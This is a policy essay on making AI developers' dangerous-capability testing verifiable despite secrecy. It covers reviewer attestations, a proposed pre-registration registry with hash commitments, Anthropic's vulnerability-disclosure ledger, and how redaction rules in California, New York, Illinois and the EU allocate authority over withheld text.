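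A reviewer can catch a developer that is mislabelling its results by reading a random sample of them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts and has filed 50 dangerous ones as harmless, much as the label "emotional lability" hid suicide attempts in Study 329. A reviewer who reads 60 transcripts chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the developer has misfiled only 10, the chance falls to about 46%, so a small sample is better at detecting frequent mislabelling than rare mislabelling. The calculation assumes that the reviewer has the expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. It also assumes that the reviewer picks the sample, since the chance could be zero if the developer picks it.

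In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. If the team can look through internal records without requesting particular documents, it might find a test that nobody had mentioned. That would help with the hardest part of an attestation, although Anthropic still decides how long the arrangement lasts.

An attestation can therefore justify a good deal of confidence in a claim whose details must stay secret, if the reviewer is competent, chooses what to examine and can publish an unwelcome conclusion. Readers can tell whether those conditions hold only if the reviewer reports on them.

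### What a sufficient attestation would state

A short public statement could cover all of this. The examples below come from an imaginary review of a developer's virology tests.

| What the reviewers would state | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
| Their qualifications | "We are two virologists and a statistician." |
| Their ties to the developer | "It gave us free use of the model but no payment. It could remove hazardous details from this statement but could not block it." |
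| What they examined and who chose it | "We checked all 1,000 scores and read 60 transcripts, which we picked at random." |
| What they asked for and didn't get | "The developer refused to show us how it trained the model." |
| Whether they saw every test | "It told us about four virology tests. We searched its records and found a fifth, which it has now added to its report." |
| Whether the tests could have detected the danger | "They would probably have detected serious help to a beginner, but not to a trained virologist." |
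| Whether the grade follows from the evidence | "Under the rule the developer set before testing, we would give the same grade." |
| What the developer withheld, why, and whether it matters | "It withheld the transcripts as hazardous and two pages on training as commercial. Only the transcripts affect the grade." |
| Any disagreement | "One of us would have given a higher risk grade." |

Very little of this would help an attacker. The sentence about what the tests could detect is the most sensitive because it hints at what the evaluators were looking for. Reviewers could make it vaguer if necessary. METR's reviews already include much of the rest, such as what its staff read, what they couldn't verify and how much control Anthropic had over publication.

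Reviewers often won't be able to vouch for every item, and they should list the gaps in their attestation rather than cover them with a general statement of confidence. For example, if they couldn't search the developer's records, they should disclose that so readers can treat the list of tests as the developer's own claim.

The developer and the reviewers should also agree before testing begins to publish the attestation whatever the results are. Otherwise, developers could publish attestations as selectively as test results.

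## Can a registry bind developers without exposing hazards?

A developer that publishes an attestation for one test can still say nothing about another. Medicine addressed this problem by making sponsors register each trial before it starts, so that anyone can notice if the results aren't published. A registry of dangerous capability tests could do the same. Its entries would have to be specific enough to hold a developer to a plan, but too vague to help an attacker.

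### What an entry would contain

Academics can already register AI studies on general research websites, as the team behind the novice laboratory trial did. A registry for developers would also need to record what they plan to withhold. This sample entry is for an imaginary developer, Northgate, and its model, Larch 3.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Entry 412, received 1 March 2027, before testing began |
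| Model | Larch 3, with its safeguards switched off |
| Domain | Biology |
| Type of test | Controlled uplift study of beginners doing harmless laboratory tasks |
| Size | 640 people for eight weeks, half with the model and half with only the internet |
| Main analysis | The share of each group that finishes every task, counting dropouts as failures |
| Threshold | "Serious help" if at least twice as many people finish with the model, "little or no help" if fewer than 1.2 times as many do, and "some help" in between |
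| Result due | 1 October 2027 |
| Withheld as hazardous | Participants' chat logs |
| Withheld as commercial | How Northgate trained the model |
| Who holds the withheld material | A government AI security institute |
| Status | Testing under way |

The threshold and the main analysis restrict Northgate the most. Northgate has to state what result would cross its threshold before it knows the outcome. OpenAI never explained what result would have put o3 over its threshold for high biological risk, so nobody could check its verdict. Northgate also can't switch from counting people who finished to counting the steps they completed, which would have changed the headline result of the novice trial.

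An attacker learns very little from this entry. It names no organism or laboratory procedure, and a large developer's decision to test its model in biology is hardly secret. Northgate also has to decide what to withhold before it knows the result, so the result can't influence that decision.

Someone other than Northgate should run the registry, date the entries and keep every earlier version. Otherwise Northgate could raise the threshold after a bad result and leave no trace of the change.

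### Comparing the registry with a model report

Suppose Northgate registers 12 tests of Larch 3 and then publishes its model report. A reader can check whether the report includes each one.

| What happened to the test | Entries |
|---|---|
| Northgate reported it under the registered rule | 7 |
| Northgate reported it under a different rule | 1 |
| Northgate cancelled it before testing began and explained why | 1 |
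| The result is overdue | 2 |
| The result isn't due yet | 1 |

Two of the ten results due are missing. If one of the eight reported tests found serious help, the share for all ten is between 10% and 30%, depending on the missing two. Northgate judged one test by a different rule. The reader can regrade it if the report gives the underlying numbers, and should otherwise treat it as a third missing result.

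The report may also describe a test that isn't in the registry. That test could be sound, but Northgate may have decided to mention it only after seeing the result. Only someone with access to Northgate's internal records could find a test that appears in neither the registry nor the report.

### Project Zero's early notices

Google's Project Zero has published a similar table for software flaws since July 2025. The team gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Under a trial announced by Willis (2025), it now also publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, listing the company, the product, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline. The team releases no technical details or demonstration code until that deadline.

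The main purpose of early notice is to speed up repairs that pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its own code months before the phone makers that use the chip send the fix to their customers. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask about the fix.

Willis denies that the notices will help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". But he expects them to draw some extra attention to unfixed flaws, and concedes that they may be an unwelcome nuisance for companies whose flaws only they can fix. The public table tracks repairs rather than attacks, so it can't show whether the notices help attackers.

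Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* does let outsiders count overdue flaws. On 3 November 2026, it listed 44 flaws still within their deadline, 57 that the companies had fixed or otherwise closed, and 6 that were overdue. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and three of those five were more than four months late. The table is less informative about whether fixes reach users, which was the reason for the trial. The date the first user's device was protected is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws.

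Willis argues that flaws in complex software should alarm nobody, so disclosing that one exists reveals little. Disclosing that a leading AI model was given a biology test also reveals little. But Project Zero eventually publishes the details of a flaw, which are mostly harmless once it is repaired, whereas a transcript of real hazardous advice would have to stay with its holder. Project Zero also reports mainly on other companies' products. An AI developer would be registering its own tests, so it would have more reason to leave one out.

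### How to commit to a secret document

A registry entry may have to omit part of the plan, such as the exact tasks in a virology test. A hash commitment lets the developer prove later that it didn't change that part. It works in four steps.

1. The developer writes the document it wants to keep secret.
2. A computer runs the document through a public formula called a hash function. One such function, SHA-3-224, turns a document of any length into a code of 56 letters and digits.
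3. The developer sends the code to the registry, which publishes it with the date.
4. When the document is due, the developer releases it, or shows it to a reviewer if it is still hazardous. Anyone who has the document can run the same formula and see whether the codes match.

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a code to the document, so publishing the code keeps the document secret. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that produce the same code either, so the developer cannot swap one document for another.

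However, the secret isn't safe if the document is easy to guess. Suppose Northgate commits to a result by hashing the words "threshold crossed: yes". An attacker who suspects this wording can hash "threshold crossed: yes" and "threshold crossed: no" and see which code matches the published one. With an ordinary laptop, the attacker can learn in less than a second that the model is dangerous.

Northgate can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the document before hashing it. A string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Northgate reveals the string when it opens the commitment, so others can check the code. It needs a new string each time, because anyone who had seen the old one could go back to guessing.

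The string doesn't let Northgate change its answer. To do that, it would need one string for "yes" and another for "no" that gave the same code, and finding such a pair is as impractical as finding any other two documents with the same code. But Northgate has to keep the string safe. If it loses the string, it can't open the commitment, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the string was lost by accident or Northgate is refusing to reveal it. The institute that holds the withheld material should therefore have a copy.

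A developer could also cheat by making many commitments and opening only the convenient ones. Before the uplift study, Northgate might secretly commit to two plans, one that counts the people who finish and another that counts the steps they complete. After seeing the results, it could open whichever plan made the model look safer. That plan would match its code, and Northgate could truthfully claim to have written it in advance.

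The registry can prevent this by allowing only one plan per entry, numbering the entries, and giving each a public due date. If Northgate made two commitments and opened one, readers would see that the other was missing. Opening both would show them that it had never settled on a plan.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company claimed the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, but more than 99% of what it had found was still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published 15 SHA-3 codes computed from secret reports and demonstrations, and promised to replace each code with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's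 maintainers.

If Anthropic had reported every flaw by the day of the announcement, the last document would have been due on 20 August. But the list of codes doesn't include the reporting dates, so outsiders can't tell when each document is due. It is also unclear how many of the 15 codes Anthropic has opened. Anthropic could easily have published a due date beside each code and a running count of the codes it had opened, without helping attackers.

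The codes prove very little until Anthropic releases the files behind them. Carlini and colleagues note that the files "could be empty". An outside body that held copies could at least confirm that the files weren't empty.

Ten days after the announcement, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" of successes. They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Opening all 15 commitments wouldn't reveal the false-alarm rate, because a model could find 15 real flaws along with a hundred false alarms or a million. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they called for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

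Anthropic moved some way towards this in May, when it launched a public ledger of the flaws its models had found. Each entry starts with only a hash of one finding and a date, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery once it has told the maintainers. It names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends, and it never removes a hash.

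By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, worked out what had happened to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not listed as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
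| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws, probably because it counts some whose details are still secret. The same page partly answers Schneier and Lie's question. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 94.2% were real. But the models produced 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the serious ones, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent him and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

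Garrity also used the ledger to check deadlines, reporting in June in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic hadn't disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit. Another 168 would reach the limit within a month. Yet *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic didn't update the ledger until about three months after its launch. Some of the delays may have been legitimate, because Anthropic's policy allowed extensions, but readers couldn't tell which ones from the ledger.

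Anthropic then changed the deadlines to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, which it announced in November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The new deadlines apply only to flaws it reports from January 2027, so they don't alter existing promises. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old limit.

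The extra time may well have protected users, but a developer that can extend its own overdue deadlines has made a weak commitment. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows the company to adjust future deadlines in "extenuating circumstances". A registry of capability tests should show the original date beside any new one and count the result as late until it is published.

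A registry would have to improve on the ledger in other ways too. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so they don't prove when a document existed. Anthropic's list of what goes into each hash also doesn't include a random string. Omitting one is probably safe for a long technical report, which nobody could guess word for word, but it would be a serious mistake for a one-word risk grade.

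More importantly, the ledger records what Anthropic's models found, not the tests Anthropic ran, so a search that turned up nothing leaves no entry. The equivalent in medicine would be a list of side effects with no list of trials.

### Would the gaps reveal dangerous subjects?

Scher considers a public registry for AI safety experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* and ends up doubtful about it. One worry is that researchers would leave out their most hazardous work, and a novice could then work out which subjects the experts were avoiding by looking for obvious gaps in the registry. Such gaps go unnoticed now because nobody has a complete list of experiments.

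Scher also suspects that this argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear overview of the field. The argument is even weaker for developers' tests if all developers use the same short list of broad domains, such as biology, chemistry and cyber. A test of an obscure biological threat would then appear as "biology" beside dozens of ordinary tests, leaving no noticeable gap.

Broad labels don't help if the domain itself is new. If a developer realises that models might assist with a kind of attack nobody has discussed in public, it could register the test with only a number, a hash, a due date and the name of the body that holds the protocol. But if only frightening tests were registered this way, the missing label would reveal which ones they were. The registry could avoid that by keeping every entry in this minimal form until testing is over, just as every finding in Anthropic's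 ledger starts with only a hash and a date. Readers would have to wait to see the threshold, but they could then use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

If the new threat's domain stayed secret after the other entries had opened, its entry would stand out. To avoid this, the registry could file it under "other", along with any harmless tests that didn't fit the usual list. This would do little to hide the entry if there were only one or two such tests a year.

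### Registered tests that never report

Leaving a registered test's results unpublished can also reveal information. Scher doesn't want registration to force researchers to publish dangerous results, but thinks outsiders might learn too much from silence after registration. Readers who know that Northgate was due to report on 1 October will wonder what it found if nothing appears.

The registry can reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish less. Northgate promises to publish a grade and send the details to the institute, so it can report a dangerous result on time without making hazardous details public. If even the grade is too sensitive to publish on time, the registry could delay every grade equally, or the institute could include the result in a pooled figure that doesn't name the model.

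Tests also go unreported for ordinary reasons, as when a developer cancels a model or finds an error in the questions. The registry needs a status for each of these, but a developer could use them to hide a bad result. In Anthropic's ledger, 2,073 of the 7,349 entries (28%) are duplicates or withdrawn. If Anthropic marked an entry this way before revealing it, the public sees only its hash and date and can't check the reason. Anthropic has a plausible explanation for the duplicates, since its models can easily find the same flaw twice, and it lowered three of its own totals when it noticed duplicates. For capability tests, the institute holding the documents could check a random sample of withdrawn entries. It should look most closely at tests that the developer withdrew after seeing some results.

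### What counts as one test?

A drug trial has a clear beginning and end, but AI developers can test a model continually while they train it. If Northgate saves 40 versions of Larch 3 and runs 25 automated tests on each, it has done 1,000 test runs. A registry with an entry for every run would make the important ones hard to find, and Northgate would probably argue that the paperwork was impossible.

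The developer could instead register each of the 25 tests once and commit to a rule for reporting the runs. For example, it might promise to publish the number of runs, the score of the version it releases and the highest score any version reached. Chance will inflate the highest of 40 scores somewhat, but readers can allow for that if they know the number of runs.

Expert red-teaming doesn't fit this format, because the specialists decide what to ask next after reading the model's last answer. Northgate could still register who they are, how many days they will have and how they will grade the help they receive. It would report anything they did beyond the plan as exploratory.

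The bigger problem is that developers can easily run many AI tests before registering them, and registration means very little if the developer already knows the result. A drug company can't quietly run a large trial, see that it failed and then register a more promising one, because each trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients. But Northgate could run a question benchmark privately in an afternoon and register it only if the model got a reassuring score.

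An outside body could limit rehearsal by choosing a core set of tests for every model and keeping the questions secret until testing starts. Northgate could still add its own tests, and readers would know which ones it had picked. The secrecy wouldn't last if the same questions were reused for each new model, so someone would have to pay for new ones. Registration would do the most good for uplift studies with human volunteers, which are much harder to rehearse.

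### What if developers ignore it?

American law requires sponsors to post trial results, but many still miss the deadline because the regulator seldom enforces it. A voluntary AI registry could fare worse. Anthropic designed its own ledger and chose the deadlines, yet it left the ledger unchanged for about three months while deadlines passed.

Public embarrassment has some effect. Garrity could count the overdue findings because Anthropic had published a list with dates, and Anthropic eventually updated the list. But embarrassment falls mainly on developers that take part. In June Garrity described Anthropic as the first organisation to disclose AI-discovered flaws "publicly enough to examine", and he examined its disclosures over the following months. Outsiders cannot count missed deadlines at rivals that publish no such list. Scher sees this as a coordination problem, since a registry is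 of little use until most of the relevant people join, and joining early is a burden for each of them.

Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by refusing to consider unregistered trials, so sponsors who wanted to publish registered theirs. AI developers don't need a journal to release a model, but they do want outside reviewers to vouch for their safety claims. Reviewers could agree to attest only to registered tests, and a reporting standard such as STREAM could include each test's registry number among the details to be reported. Developers would then have a reason to register the tests they wanted to cite, but not the ones they hoped nobody would ask about. To cover those, the registry would need the force of law or a reviewer with unrestricted access to the developer's records.

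## Who decides what may be withheld?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules on what large AI developers must publish about their models' most serious risks. All four let developers remove some text. How far readers can trust the published text depends largely on who decides what to remove.

### Three possible arrangements

Northgate, the imaginary developer of Larch 3, might want to cut three passages from its model report. They cover the computing power it used for training, the prompts that got dangerous help from the model, and a disagreement among its experts about whether the model had crossed the danger threshold. The computing power would interest rivals and the prompts would interest attackers, but the disagreement would only embarrass Northgate.

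If Northgate decides alone, it can delete all three passages without telling anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary tiers leave developers in roughly this position.

If Northgate decides what to withhold but must give its reasons, readers see three blacked-out passages with a reason beside each, and they can ask why a report needs so many. But Northgate can write "public safety" beside the passage that hides the disagreement, and nobody outside the company can tell that the reason is false.

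If an authority with the full file decides what may be withheld, an official reads the disagreement, finds nothing in it that would help an attacker, and refuses to let it be redacted.

The European Medicines Agency makes the final decision on what a company may black out in a clinical study report, so a company can't hide a passage just by giving a plausible reason. When companies chose their own redactions in the Danish trial protocols, they blacked out passages on adverse events.

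The agency has the full report because companies must submit it to get permission to sell a drug. The three American state laws don't require AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, so a regulator won't have the full report unless another rule gives it access.

Someone needs the power to correct what the public sees, as well as access to the file. An FDA officer who reviewed Study 329 in 2002 considered it a failure, but doctors went on reading an article that called the drug effective.

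### California: justify the redaction and keep the original

California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include these in a model report. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

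A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts. A cyberattack counts if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, but helping a human hacker who stays in charge doesn't seem to, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to summarise tests of that kind of help.

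The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". This avoids counting textbook material against a model. But an AI model can help an attacker by finding and combining scattered public facts, and a developer might wrongly use the exclusion to dismiss that help.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to obey another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the removed text for five years.

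They only have to give that description "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The exception makes sense for hazards, because too precise a description of a new biological threat could point attackers towards it. But it also applies to trade secrets, so a company could give a vague reason for a commercial redaction and claim that a clearer one would help its rivals.

SB 53 does not require the developer to give the state the unredacted text. California's attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect wrongdoing. That reason would most likely come from an employee. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and an unnecessary redaction would be a violation.

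Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. This is a simple form of tiered access, in which officials see more than the public but still see only what the developer chose to summarise.

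### New York: a stronger rule, then a weaker one

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version would have given outsiders much more access than the replacement. It would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials and hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A summary on JD Supra notes that developers could redact the copies they sent to officials, so officials would probably have had to ask for the full text. Developers would also have had to keep records of the specific tests they used and the results. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* contrasts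 this with SB 53, which relies on truthful public summaries and records the company keeps for itself.

The final version omits the audit and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require recording each test or showing officials the unredacted documents. Its redaction clause uses almost the same wording as California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

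New York created an office within its financial regulator that can write further rules. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would improve safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough for the office to require a list of every dangerous capability evaluation, and perhaps a registry. The office can also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it should be less likely to run short of staff.

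### Illinois: an auditor who can read behind the black boxes

Illinois requires the audit that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, calls its annual independent audits a first in the United States. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

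Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be able to read the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the law. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings.

The developer can also make the auditor read the documents on its premises, without taking notes, making copies or removing anything. GSK imposed similar restrictions on the researchers who reanalysed Study 329. Such restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they would make it slow to compare hundreds of test results.

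The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the section of the law that contains the redaction clause. This appears to let the auditor judge whether each redaction was necessary, a task that neither California nor New York gives to an outsider. The auditor must report any material departure from the rules and recommend improvements.

But the auditor can't restore a missing passage. The developer publishes the audit report, along with a high-level summary, and may redact the report on the same grounds as its other documents. Suppose the auditor wrote that Northgate had hidden its experts' disagreement without good reason. Northgate could try to redact that sentence too, since it describes the hidden passage. Northgate would need a lawful ground, but it would again make the decision itself.

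The state also receives the redacted audit report, and the developer may keep its redactions even when officials request access. The law exempts "any unredacted version" the state holds from public records requests, although no clause requires the developer to hand one over. Legislators may have expected officials to obtain it during an investigation. Under the law as written, a private auditor chosen by the developer will routinely see more than the attorney general who enforces it.

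### Europe: the regulator reads more than the public

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give a full report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. They publish a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out material that would undermine their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

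The AI Office can therefore compare the public summary with the longer report, which American state officials can't routinely do. It might notice, for example, that a developer had described a worrying biology result as "within expected limits". But the code doesn't require the AI Office to approve each omission before publication, the way Europe's drug regulator approves omissions from clinical study reports.

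| Rule | Who routinely sees the full version | Grounds for removing text | Must the developer announce the removal? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only the developer | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, with a reason, as far as secrecy allows | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only the developer | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
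| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Protection of safety measures, sensitive commercial information | No explicit duty to mark each removal | None in the code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The American penalties are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be covered. A developer can be fined only if the state's attorney general brings a case, and the laws in New York and Illinois expressly deny everyone else the right to sue over a violation.

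### A summary can omit a test without any redaction

Each of the three state laws requires summaries of the assessments that a developer carried out under its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer writes the framework, so it has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as an assessment. None of the laws requires it to publish a list of its tests.

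Suppose Northgate runs 12 biology tests of Larch 3, and two suggest that the model could seriously help a beginner. Northgate treats all 12 as a single assessment and writes, "Our biology assessment found that the model remained below our threshold." It hasn't blacked anything out, so it doesn't have to explain a redaction or keep an unredacted version. Readers don't know that there were 12 tests or that two were alarming.

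Northgate would still be taking a legal risk. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could argue that the summary misled readers by leaving out the two tests, but would first have to learn about them. The ban also doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Northgate would reply that its experts had weighed all 12 results and honestly thought the two were flukes, which might be true.

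An Illinois auditor has a better chance of finding the two tests, because the law grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But an auditor who only compared the published summary with its unredacted version would miss them, since they would appear in neither. The AI Office faces a similar problem if a developer leaves a test out of its full report. These rules help an outsider see what has been redacted, but only a complete list of tests would show that one had been left out of the document altogether.

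Illinois requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. If developers used similar categories, researchers could collect the results automatically and notice when a developer stopped reporting on virology, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped testing.

### Trade secrets and security

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 list trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction but treat them alike. A developer can remove a passage on either ground, and in both cases it explains as much as it thinks it safely can. The laws don't expressly require it to name a single ground for each redaction, so it might write "trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety" beside every one.

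The two kinds of claim need different checks.

| | Trade secret | Security hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Who might exploit the passage | A rival company | An attacker |
| Who can judge the claim | Someone who knows what rivals already know | A specialist in the threat |
| When the reason may expire | When rivals learn or overtake the method | When someone fixes the weakness, which may never happen in biology |
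| What to do if the passage affects the safety verdict | The public's interest may justify publishing it | Keep it from the public, but let an independent expert check it |

When a single label gives both "public safety" and "trade secrets" as reasons for a redaction, the commercial reason becomes harder to challenge. Many readers would accept that a company should hide a recipe for a biological weapon, but few would accept that it should hide evidence about one to protect its profits. With the combined label, they can't object to the commercial reason without seeming to demand the recipe. An official who might have rejected the commercial reason on its own has to worry about causing a catastrophe.

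Some passages raise both commercial and security concerns. A description of how Northgate trained Larch 3 to refuse dangerous requests could help a rival build a better product and help an attacker get round the training. The developer could state beside the redaction whether it would still withhold the passage if every competitor already knew it. If it would, the redaction rests on the security reason, and a specialist should check that reason. If not, the developer should have to defend the redaction on commercial grounds alone.

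Existing laws may punish a developer that lies about its reasons for withholding information. If Northgate called its experts' disagreement a safety hazard when it was only embarrassing, the attorney general could argue that the company had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the case would depend on internal documents, and Northgate could defend itself by showing that it honestly, if mistakenly, thought the passage was dangerous.

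### What 2026 can show about redaction

It is too early to judge how these rules work. In 2026 developers could follow SB 53 and the EU code, but the RAISE Act and SB 315 had not taken effect. Courts have had little time to settle how much danger makes a redaction "necessary".

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that year's most carefully documented example of redaction. Its footnotes gave a reason for each redaction, much as SB 53 would require. METR could question those reasons only because Anthropic had voluntarily let it read the redacted passages. A California developer could refuse such a review, give the same reasons, and still comply with the law.

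Counting redactions isn't enough, though. METR also found weaknesses in an employee survey that Anthropic had summarised rather than redacted, so a law on redaction wouldn't have revealed them.

Outsiders who suspect an abuse have fewer options than the researchers who obtained drug trial protocols from the Danish authorities. California's officials don't normally hold the unredacted AI documents, so outsiders can't get them through a public records request.

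The main dispute so far has been over what the laws should require. New York passed an annual audit requirement and then removed it, and Illinois adopted one about three months later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit as the notable difference between the Illinois law and the two it copied. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because leading developers operate in all three states. If so, an Illinois audit could check reports that people read everywhere.

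### Should developers keep the decision?

Developers can decide faster than a regulator. A company may release several models a year and discover a weakness the night before a launch. If every redaction needed approval, the public might wait months for a safety report on a model already in use. Europe's drug regulator stopped publishing most trial reports for about five years, and an AI safety report delayed that long would be nearly useless.

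Developers also know more about their models than regulators do. Their staff wrote the tests, read the transcripts and know which prompts still work. New York has put a financial regulator in charge of its law, while California and Illinois rely on emergency management agencies. None of these agencies is likely to employ a virologist. An official who didn't recognise a dangerous detail might order the developer to publish it, and it couldn't be withdrawn once it was public.

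Governments also leak, and a single collection of the most hazardous files from several developers would especially tempt thieves. Legislators seem to share this concern, since California restricts even summaries of internal risk to officials with a specific need to know.

These are good reasons to involve developers in the decision, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. The Vioxx article left out three heart attacks, even though the people who wrote it knew far more about the trial than its readers did. A developer can use its expertise to recognise a dangerous passage, but also to write a convincing excuse for hiding a harmless one. The need for speed doesn't require giving the developer the last word either. It could publish its redacted report at once, and an authority could then have 60 days to read the full version and order the company to restore anything it had removed without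 good reason, so unjustified redactions wouldn't be permanent.

To reduce the risk of leaks, officials could read the file at the developer's offices, under the rules that Illinois allows for auditors, and leave the documents there. A state that lacked a virologist could borrow one from an institute that tests AI models. It could also be allowed to reject commercial redactions itself but be required to get specialist advice before rejecting redactions made for security.

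An authority would still make mistakes. The bird flu board read Fouchier's full manuscript and split 12 to 6 on whether to publish it, and one member accused officials of steering the result. Governments may also want to hide a finding, particularly if their security agencies want to use the capability it describes. So the authority should publish its reasons and any dissent, as the board did, and report how often it sides with developers.

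Parts of this arrangement already exist. The AI Office receives the fuller report, Illinois will give an auditor access to the redacted material, and New York's office can write new reporting rules. But none of the four rules yet gives someone who has read the full file a routine way to overrule the developer and restore a withheld passage.
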